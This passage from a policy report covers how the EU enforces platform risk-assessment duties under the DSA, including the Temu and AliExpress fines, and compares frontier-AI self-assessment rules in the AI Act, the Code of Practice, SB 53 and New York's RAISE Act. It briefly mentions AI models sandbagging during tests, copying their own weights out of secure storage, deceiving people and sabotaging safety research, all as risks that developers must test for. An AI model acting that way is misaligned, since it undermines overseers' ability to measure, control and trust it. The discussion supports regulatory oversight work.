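The Commission has also made it harder for others to judge the assessments. It refused a journalist's request for X's first risk assessment, presuming that all such reports are confidential. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that this was maladministration and recommended that the Commission examine this particular report and release as much of it as possible. She later confirmed the finding, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

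### Two early cases

A DSA investigation has two main stages, unless the company settles by making binding commitments. If the Commission suspects a breach, it sends the company its provisional view, called preliminary findings. The company can then read the file and reply. A non-compliance decision is the Commission's final view. It can bring a fine, and the company can challenge it in court.

In the spring of 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in France and Spain with a programme that rewarded users for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened proceedings in April because it believed TikTok had not assessed the programme's risks before launch. TikTok suspended the programme within days, and the case ended in August when TikTok committed to keeping the programme out of the EU permanently. The Commission moved quickly partly because it only had to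 decide whether TikTok had assessed the risks in time, not whether the assessment was good enough.

The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for deceptive design and poor transparency, not for how X handled systemic risk. X then had to submit an action plan. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that the Board doubted some of the measures were sufficient, but that the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it. The Board's opinion does not bind the Commission.

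### Temu's first assessment

Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace that entered the EU in 2023, had 93.7 million monthly users there by mid-2025. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined it €200 million for its risk assessment alone, and left open whether Temu had done enough to reduce the risk. The case is therefore the clearest test so far of what a self-assessment must contain.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) identifies three faults, all concerning illegal products.

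Temu described the risks of online shopping in general instead of examining its own marketplace. It could have used public reports and product tests about Temu specifically. A regulator cannot learn from such a general assessment whether Temu is more dangerous than its competitors.

Temu had also seriously underestimated how often its customers come across illegal items. To check, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products as ordinary customers would and examine them. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium or high risks, because they contained too much of certain chemicals or had detachable parts that could choke a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance in the product categories those authorities had tested.

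Finally, Temu had not properly assessed how its own design could spread illegal products. Temu recommends products to shoppers and pays influencers a commission on the sales they bring in. Either system can put one seller's faulty charger in front of thousands of people. Catalina Goanta, a law scholar at Utrecht University, said the Commission had never before treated influencer marketing as a risk factor under Article 34 (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

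The Commission's announcement does not give the mystery shopping's failure rates or the number of products tested. Chargers and baby toys are also categories in which one would expect safety problems, so the results do not show what share of all products on Temu is illegal. But buying products and testing them in a laboratory, which Temu could have done itself, was enough to disprove Temu's claim that the risk was low.

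BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, complained about Temu in May 2024, before Temu's duties under Article 34 began. In February 2025 it published its own tests of toys from the site. Some of the toys contained up to 240 times the permitted amount of phthalates, a group of chemicals that may damage fertility. Those results came too late for the 2024 assessment, but the Commission also considered an interim report that Temu wrote in 2025.

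The table counts the months from the day Temu's first assessment was due.

| Date | Event | Months (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 May 2024 | Commission designates Temu | −4 |
| 30 September 2024 | Special duties begin and first assessment is due | 0 |
| 31 October 2024 | Commission opens proceedings | 1 |
| 28 July 2025 | Preliminary findings | 10 |
| 28 May 2026 | Decision and fine | 20 |
| 28 August 2026 | Deadline for Temu's action plan | 23 |
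| 26 October 2026 | Commission accepts the plan | 25 |
| Late February 2027 | Deadline for carrying it out | 29 |

The first two dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission decision designating Temu as a Very Large Online Platform*. Fortune (2025) reported that the EU dated the assessment to October 2024, so the Commission opened its case within weeks of Temu finishing it. The Commission then took almost 19 months to reach a decision, by which time Temu's next annual assessment was also due. Until that decision, the only official judgment on whether the first assessment was good enough was provisional.

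After the fine, officials told reporters that Temu would have to produce a "state-of-the-art risk assessment" that drew on science and working controls over its sellers and their goods, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026). The plan the Commission accepted in October follows the three criticisms closely. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to see whether its safeguards reduce them. It will also look for gaps in its moderation, examine its recommender systems, and study how sellers exploit its features to promote illegal goods. Temu must write an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan*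 (2026).

All of these steps produce knowledge but don't directly remove dangerous toys from sale, because the decision covered only the duty to assess risk. The European Commission addressed the duty to reduce risk on 17 November 2026, when *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* described Temu's product checks and seller penalties as ineffective and its moderation as weak. These findings are still provisional.

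Nine days later, national consumer authorities used a different law to get concrete changes from Temu. Temu committed to stop pressuring customers with fake "almost sold out" claims and to end games such as "spin the wheel" that customers had to play before they could shop, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). Consumer law already prohibits misleading and pressuring customers, so the authorities could object to these practices without first judging how well Temu had studied them. The Commission opened a DSA investigation of Temu's addictive features in October 2024 but had not reached a decision in it when it fined Temu in May.

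### AliExpress and its single metric

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA penalty up to then. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that AliExpress had breached its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties are in Articles 34 and 35. The Commission had said it would find both articles breached if it confirmed its preliminary findings of June 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*.

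CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* reproduces the Commission's reasons for fining AliExpress €550 million. The Commission found that AliExpress had overestimated how well its system for finding and removing illegal products worked, and had not realistically compared the number of its human moderators with their workload. AliExpress had also failed to assess how its recommendations and advertising made the problem worse. The Commission's tests showed that it recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them.

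The Commission found that the assessment's only quantitative indicator did not properly measure whether moderation stopped illegal products from appearing, or from reappearing in a similar form. Reappearance matters for a marketplace because a seller who loses a listing can upload the same toy with a new photograph. The marketplace can then report more and more removals while customers see just as many dangerous toys.

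The Commission compared AliExpress's mitigation rules with what happened in practice. AliExpress had a policy of penalising sellers of illegal goods, but shops stayed open after being penalised. Sellers could avoid strict product checks by listing an item in the wrong category, because too few staff verified the categories. A compulsory system for checking sellers' right to use a brand was also short of staff and easy to evade. Some illegal products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress detected them.

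AliExpress had settled other parts of the same investigation in June 2025, when it made binding commitments on matters such as advertising transparency and the tracing of sellers, and accepted an independent trustee to monitor them. The commitments did not cover risk assessment, and AliExpress was still fined over it.

In both marketplace cases, the Commission relied on the company's assessments, the company's answers to questions, information from third parties, and tests. The Commission's announcements do not list an audit among the main evidence. KPMG's first audit of AliExpress could not have helped much with the central question because it gave no conclusion on Articles 34 and 35. The Commission had to do the testing that an auditor might have done two years earlier.

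Neither fine was large relative to the service's size. Temu's comes to about €2 per monthly EU user, and AliExpress's to slightly less than €3. The Commission treated the DSA's newness as a mitigating circumstance in the AliExpress case, but it may not do so for later offenders.

### What a sufficient assessment now needs

The two decisions put some content into the word "diligently", which Article 34 leaves undefined. Law firms have begun to describe the result as a standard. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) concludes that assessments must be evidence-based and specific to the platform. After the second fine, Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) added "meaningful metrics" on safeguards. The Commission has not published these points as a checklist, but its criticisms imply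 at least the following requirements:

- The company uses evidence about its own service, including tests and reports by outsiders.
- Its estimate of how often users meet the harm is consistent with what an independent test would find.
- It examines how its recommendations, advertising and paid promotion could spread the harm.
- It checks whether its safeguards have enough staff for the work they are supposed to do.
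- It measures whether the safeguards prevent the harm, including when the same harm returns in another form.

Many of the published assessments would probably fall short of this standard. X rated its safeguards mainly by how well documented and repeatable they were, and a company can score well on that scale even as its moderators fall further behind. TikTok's count of removals has much the same weakness as AliExpress's indicator. The Commission has not applied its reasoning to either company's figures, and it may treat speech differently from shopping. But auditors who complained that they had no criteria for Article 34 could now use several of these points. They can check whether an assessment contains a measure of recurrence without interpreting the whole law.

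The standard doesn't include a limit, and the announcements don't specify what share of chargers may be faulty before the risk is too high. The standard is also strongest where harm is easy to test. A laboratory can establish that a toy contains an illegal chemical, and two laboratories will usually agree. No comparable test exists for harm to public debate, and neither decision specifies what evidence would be enough.

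### What companies, courts and Washington object to

Temu called its fine disproportionate and said that the decision concerned its first assessment, which "does not reflect the current state of our systems". The claim about its current systems is probably true, given how long the case took, and is a good reason to look at Temu's later assessments before drawing conclusions about the company today. It is weaker as a defence, because the duty applied in full from the first year and Temu's main mistake was to leave its own business out of the assessment, which it should have avoided even without experience of the DSA.

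AliExpress also called its fine disproportionate and said that the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" and its later improvements. But the Commission's criticism was that the framework on paper differed from what happened on the platform. To answer that, AliExpress would need figures on illegal products, and its public statement contains none. DW (2026) reported that the company planned to appeal, while Eunews noted that AliExpress had not said so in its statement.

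The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) objects more generally that the duties "rely on self-incrimination", because a platform must explain why its service is dangerous and what it is doing about the danger, then wait for the Commission to decide whether that was enough. The standard is so vague that companies cannot know in advance what will satisfy the regulator.

The complaint about vagueness was fair in 2024, and it still is for risks other than illegal products. The two decisions give less support to the complaint about self-incrimination. The Commission fined Temu for understating a risk and AliExpress for overstating its safeguards, so franker assessments would have helped both companies meet the duty to assess. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm that expects to pay for whatever it finds has reason not to look. The Temu fine works against that incentive by penalizing a failure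 to look, but it is unclear whether the fine is large enough.

In *From First to Second Iteration*, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy warn that enforcement so far may entrench a model in which companies concentrate on compliance instead of redesigning their services. Temu's action plan, with its analyses and metrics, could have the same result unless the Commission also pursues the case on mitigation.

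The courts have so far settled little about how good an assessment has to be. X has challenged its fine before the EU's General Court, alleging procedural flaws and bias, but that fine was about transparency. Several other companies have disputed their designation as very large platforms, and those cases decide only who must carry out an assessment. Peers records that Zalando and Amazon lost in the General Court and have appealed to the Court of Justice, and that the General Court rejected Stripchat's challenge in October 2026. Three other pornographic services are still waiting for a judgment.

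The US government objects to the law itself, which it has described as akin to censorship. In December 2025, after the fine against X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to suppress speech. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which ran the test of YouTube's eating disorder recommendations. Such measures make it harder for outsiders to produce the kind of evidence that exposed Temu.

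Scott thinks this pressure shaped the Board's first report, which repeatedly presents the DSA as protecting free expression and warns that platforms may remove too much. Critics still accused regulators of pushing platforms towards more intervention against speech, according to Brussels Signal's *EU ‘disregards censorship concerns’ in review of online policing law* (2025).

A duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" could lead a nervous company to remove lawful posts. But that risk has little bearing on the fines for poor risk assessment, which concerned faulty chargers, unsafe toys and counterfeit goods on two Chinese marketplaces. The law also doesn't single out American firms, since by Peers's count nearly half of the companies with designated services are from elsewhere.

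### Provisional findings on addictive design and scams

The Commission's provisional findings on social media look more closely at how the services are designed. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users' well-being. It thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that users could too easily dismiss its screen-time tools. TikTok rejected the findings. PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) describes a similar case about addictive design on Instagram. Neither case had led to a fine before the AliExpress decision in July.

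If the Commission confirms its view of TikTok, it will extend the standard from the marketplace cases to a harm that laboratory tests cannot establish. The evidence would be TikTok's own usage data, which outsiders do not have but TikTok could easily include in its risk assessment. TikTok could still argue that long hours of use at night are a poor measure of harm, and that dispute is harder to resolve than whether a charger is safe.

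On 3 December 2026 the European Commission addressed scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) estimates that millions of these advertisements have been viewed billions of times in the EU. Some use AI-generated or altered images of public figures to suggest that those figures made money from an investment. Clicking on one usually leads to a fraudulent website, which may ask for payment details.

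The Commission provisionally concluded that Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe this risk was, and did not examine tactics that scammers use repeatedly. It also thinks Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. Its suggested remedies include verifying advertisers' identities, training reviewers to recognise scams, and exchanging warnings with banks.

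Watolla notes that Meta's 2024 assessments added a category for deceptive and misleading behaviour, which includes attempts to defraud users. According to the Commission, Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, but the risk remained "largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual assessments. Temu is accused of underestimating its problem, whereas Meta is accused of reporting the same problem every year without learning enough from it to reduce it.

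The case is also a harder test of the self-incrimination argument than the marketplace fines were, because the Commission is using Meta's own reports to show that Meta knew of the risk. A company's lawyers might conclude that it should have written less, but omitting scams would have exposed Meta to a finding under Article 34, and the Commission had other sources, including complaints received through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. Meta can now read the file and reply. The Commission opened the investigation in April 2024, so the last three of those four annual assessments fell due during the investigation.

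## What must frontier AI developers assess about their own models?

The Commission also enforces a self-assessment duty on frontier AI developers under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024. California has had a similar duty since January 2026, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. Like the DSA, all three laws leave the first judgement to the company, but they require it to assess what a model can do.

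### Which models the EU duties cover

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, sets three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

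High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. If a much older chatbot could have written the same fraudulent email, a developer can argue that such fraud is not a systemic risk of its new model. A platform cannot make this argument under the DSA, because it must assess fraud on its service even if every rival has the same problem.

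The law uses computing power as a rough substitute for testing every model's capabilities. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would do that many in less than 12 days. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as under review in May 2026, but its *Article 51* shows that it was still 10^25 in the law on 27 July 2026.

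Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 55 as it has stood since July 2026. It requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, releasing or using the model;
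- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

These duties have applied since August 2025. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It did not postpone Article 55. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. For those images, legislators decided what is unacceptable themselves instead of relying on a company's assessment.

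### What the Commission can do about a bad assessment

The Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, and have a model restricted or recalled.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), and any access that the developer's own employees have to test a model. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests. It may also appoint outside experts, and when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of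 a breach, before it opens formal proceedings.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is half the DSA's, and the fixed sum applies only to developers with turnover below €500 million.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office treats technical discussions with developers as "a first tool of choice" and uses its formal powers only when discussion is not enough. That may be sensible while both sides are still working out how to test models, but outsiders learn little from private discussions.

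Using these powers also takes expertise. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The AI Office has far fewer companies to supervise than American food inspectors had, but their products are much harder to inspect.

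### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Article 55 is about as vague as Article 34 of the DSA, but AI developers, unlike companies covered by the DSA, had a detailed official method to follow before enforcement began. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out that method in a 40-page chapter on safety and security, which turns Article 55's four duties into ten commitments.

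The Code is voluntary. The Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance and takes a developer's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. But following the Code is not conclusive proof that a developer has obeyed the law, and developers who don't sign must show compliance another way.

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Meta had argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many companies assess systemic risk, because the safety chapter applies only to the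 few that make the most advanced models.

### From framework to release decision

A signatory first writes a safety framework stating which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how it acts. In the framework, the signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. At least once a year after releasing a model, the signatory must check whether the framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it.

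For each model, the developer then identifies the risks. Every signatory has to assess these four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
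- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also consider a much longer list of possible risks, including discrimination, the concentration of power, and harm to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. It decides for itself which of these are systemic risks of its model. A developer that wants a short assessment could therefore leave them out and assess only the four mandatory risks.

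A developer assessing cyber offence, for example, writes scenarios, such as a criminal gang with little expertise using the model to attack a hospital. It collects evidence that does not depend on the model, including past attacks and expert opinion, and then tests the model. The testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, using at least the skill and tools that the gang would have. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse than it could because it detects that it is being tested, a problem that platform auditors never had to consider with recommender systems.

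The developer next estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows either a number or a word such as "moderate", so some estimates could be as hard to check as the platforms' scores.

An AI developer can measure the effect of its safeguards better than a platform can. Google had no record of its services without safeguards, but AI developers often have a version of the model with few or none, and the Code requires testers to have access to it if it exists. The developer can run the same test on that version and the safeguarded one and compare the results. It must also test whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them, whereas X mostly rated how well its safeguards were documented.

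Finally, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. For cyber offence, a lower tier might be a model that saves a trained hacker time, and a higher tier might be a model that lets a beginner break into a hospital network. The developer must leave a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities or safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before developing the model further, using it inside the company or releasing it.

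The DSA has no such stopping rule. But the Code does not set the tiers or a maximum level of risk, so the developer only has to stop at a limit it chose itself. It must justify that choice to the AI Office, which can challenge it.

Protecting the model against theft is a separate commitment. The developer must plan for attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This is one of the few benchmarks the Code itself sets. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

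### What the AI Office receives

The developer records its reasoning in a model report, which the AI Office should have by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report without delay. The AI Office can therefore receive the full evidence after people have started using the model.

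The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It must include all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, how the testers got them, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Choosing examples at random is a small but useful protection because it prevents a developer from showing only those that make the model look safe. The AI Office can ask for more. The developer must also describe the limitations of its safeguards.

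The developer must update the report if its justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a change that makes the model more capable. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which start when the developer learns that its model was involved or has good reason to suspect it. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, including harm to mental health. A cybersecurity breach can include a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The developer then sends further reports at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and submits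 a final report within 60 days after that.

### When outsiders test the model

The Code requires independent external evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and adequate access, time and computing power. The Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Evaluators test what the model can do, which is the kind of work that DSA auditors mostly left undone. But they do not go through the developer's legal duties and reach a conclusion on each, as a DSA auditor does, and nobody outside the company has to certify that the developer followed the Code.

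The Code does not specify who pays the evaluators. The developer appoints them, and they count as independent only if they have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on it. It is unclear whether an ordinary fee would create such dependence, particularly if the evaluator is a small organisation with one or two large clients.

Under one of the two exceptions, a developer can go without external evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

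The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must know of no change that would materially increase the risk. This is reasonable for a cheaper, weaker version of an existing model, and a developer's most capable new model would rarely qualify. The weak point is the choice of reference model. A developer can use any model released before the Code was published in July 2025, if it knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the Code's process or been tested externally.

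After release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code sets no deadline for publication. Platforms, by contrast, must publish the results of every assessment.

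### California and New York

California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. As signed in September 2025, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. It places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

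SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. This definition largely overlaps with the Code's four risks, but it leaves out manipulation and excludes slow harm spread over millions of users.

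Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* lists the law's main duties. Developers must publish a report before releasing a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company, which the public would otherwise have little chance of noticing. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

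The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. A large developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own published framework, so its promises there are enforceable, but it can limit what it can be penalized for by promising less.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in their assessments, but it does not require an outside audit. An earlier draft would have required one every year from 2030. According to the California State Assembly, the delay was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

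New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's SB 53. The National Law Review had expected the amended law to use California's $500 million revenue threshold, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

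New York will require large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to notify the state's Department of Financial Services of safety incidents. A new office in that department will have broad power to write further rules, so these duties could become stricter without a new law. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the Attorney General can also enforce some of them.

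Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a requirement for a yearly independent third-party audit with a published summary. New York probably dropped this requirement when it rewrote the law to follow California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but AlgeriaTech News' *What the RAISE Act Does* reports that it rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

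Politicians in Washington have tried to override such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. When she signed the amendments in March, there was still no federal frontier AI law to replace the states' rules, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

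### ChatGPT under the platform rules

ChatGPT now also falls under Articles 34 to 37 of the DSA, because the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, points out that the Commission is applying rules for search engines to a service that writes its own answers.

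OpenAI's first DSA assessment is not yet due. Press reports disagree on when OpenAI must comply, and Stanciuc's article gives both the end of November and four months. But the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that the deadline is "by January 2027", which fits four months from a notification on 31 August.

The DSA applies to ChatGPT as a service, while the AI Act applies to the models behind it, so what OpenAI must examine differs between them. Article 34 of the DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks to minors and mental well-being, such as a lonely teenager coming to depend on the chatbot. Under the Code, OpenAI must consider public mental health but can conclude that it is not a systemic risk of the model. The DSA, however, does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that when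 a model is part of a designated service, a DSA assessment can fulfil the corresponding AI Act duties, except for significant risks that the DSA does not cover.

OpenAI will also need a DSA auditor. The large audit firms have declined to give assurance on how platforms' algorithms work, and an audit of ChatGPT that excluded its algorithms would cover very little of the service.

The table compares the DSA with the three AI regimes. They differ most in their fines. For a developer with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €600 million under the DSA and €300 million under the AI Act, while California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach a similar sum.

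| | DSA | AI Act and Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the risk thresholds? | The company, if it sets any | The developer, which must justify them to the AI Office | The developer | The developer, subject to any new state rules |
| Who checks? | An audit firm every year, and the Commission | The AI Office; external evaluators test models, with exceptions | The state; no outside audit | The state; probably no outside audit |
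| Who pays the checker? | The company pays the auditor | The EU funds the AI Office; the Code does not specify who pays evaluators | The state | No outside checker to pay, if the audit is gone |
| What does the public see? | Assessment results, mitigation measures and audit report, with cuts | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Framework and a report on each new model, with cuts | Framework and transparency reports |
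| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, or possibly $3 million for repeated ones |

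## What have AI developers' own risk assessments shown so far?

Under the Code of Practice, only the AI Office receives a developer's full model reports, so outsiders have to judge developers by what they publish, mainly safety frameworks and risk reports on their current models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework by late 2025.

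Most frameworks cover the same few dangers, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they differ in how they define risk tiers, how often companies test, and how much margin companies leave between test results and thresholds. They also differ in how companies respond when a model crosses a threshold. One may include deleting the model's weights, while another provides only for a pause in development.

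These differences make the frameworks about as hard to compare as the platforms' first risk assessments. But outsiders can still cite one company's practices to challenge another's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that when a developer publishes detailed thresholds or hires outside auditors, it is harder for its competitors to call such steps impractical.

A framework is mostly a set of promises, and developers have kept earlier promises unevenly. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* compared companies' conduct with their earlier voluntary commitments. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights.

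### A dispute over one sentence

An early complaint under SB 53, which makes a large developer's framework enforceable, showed how much can depend on the wording.

OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards even though the model had reached the "high" level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered this a misreading but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had written that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods.

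OpenAI may have meant this all along, but it published the clarification together with the model that benefited from it, so outsiders had no previously published interpretation to hold it to. The platforms' auditors had a similar problem with company benchmarks, although Facebook's 72-hour limit was at least specific enough to criticize.

### From threat to threshold

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. One threat it covers is that AI will automate AI research, so that dangerous capabilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. This part of the reports is the easiest to check from start to finish, because METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed it twice.

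In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Its evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey revealed little. METR recommended a bigger sample, finer answer options and different framing, and noted that earlier researchers had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

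METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research while people still did some of the work. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the company's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

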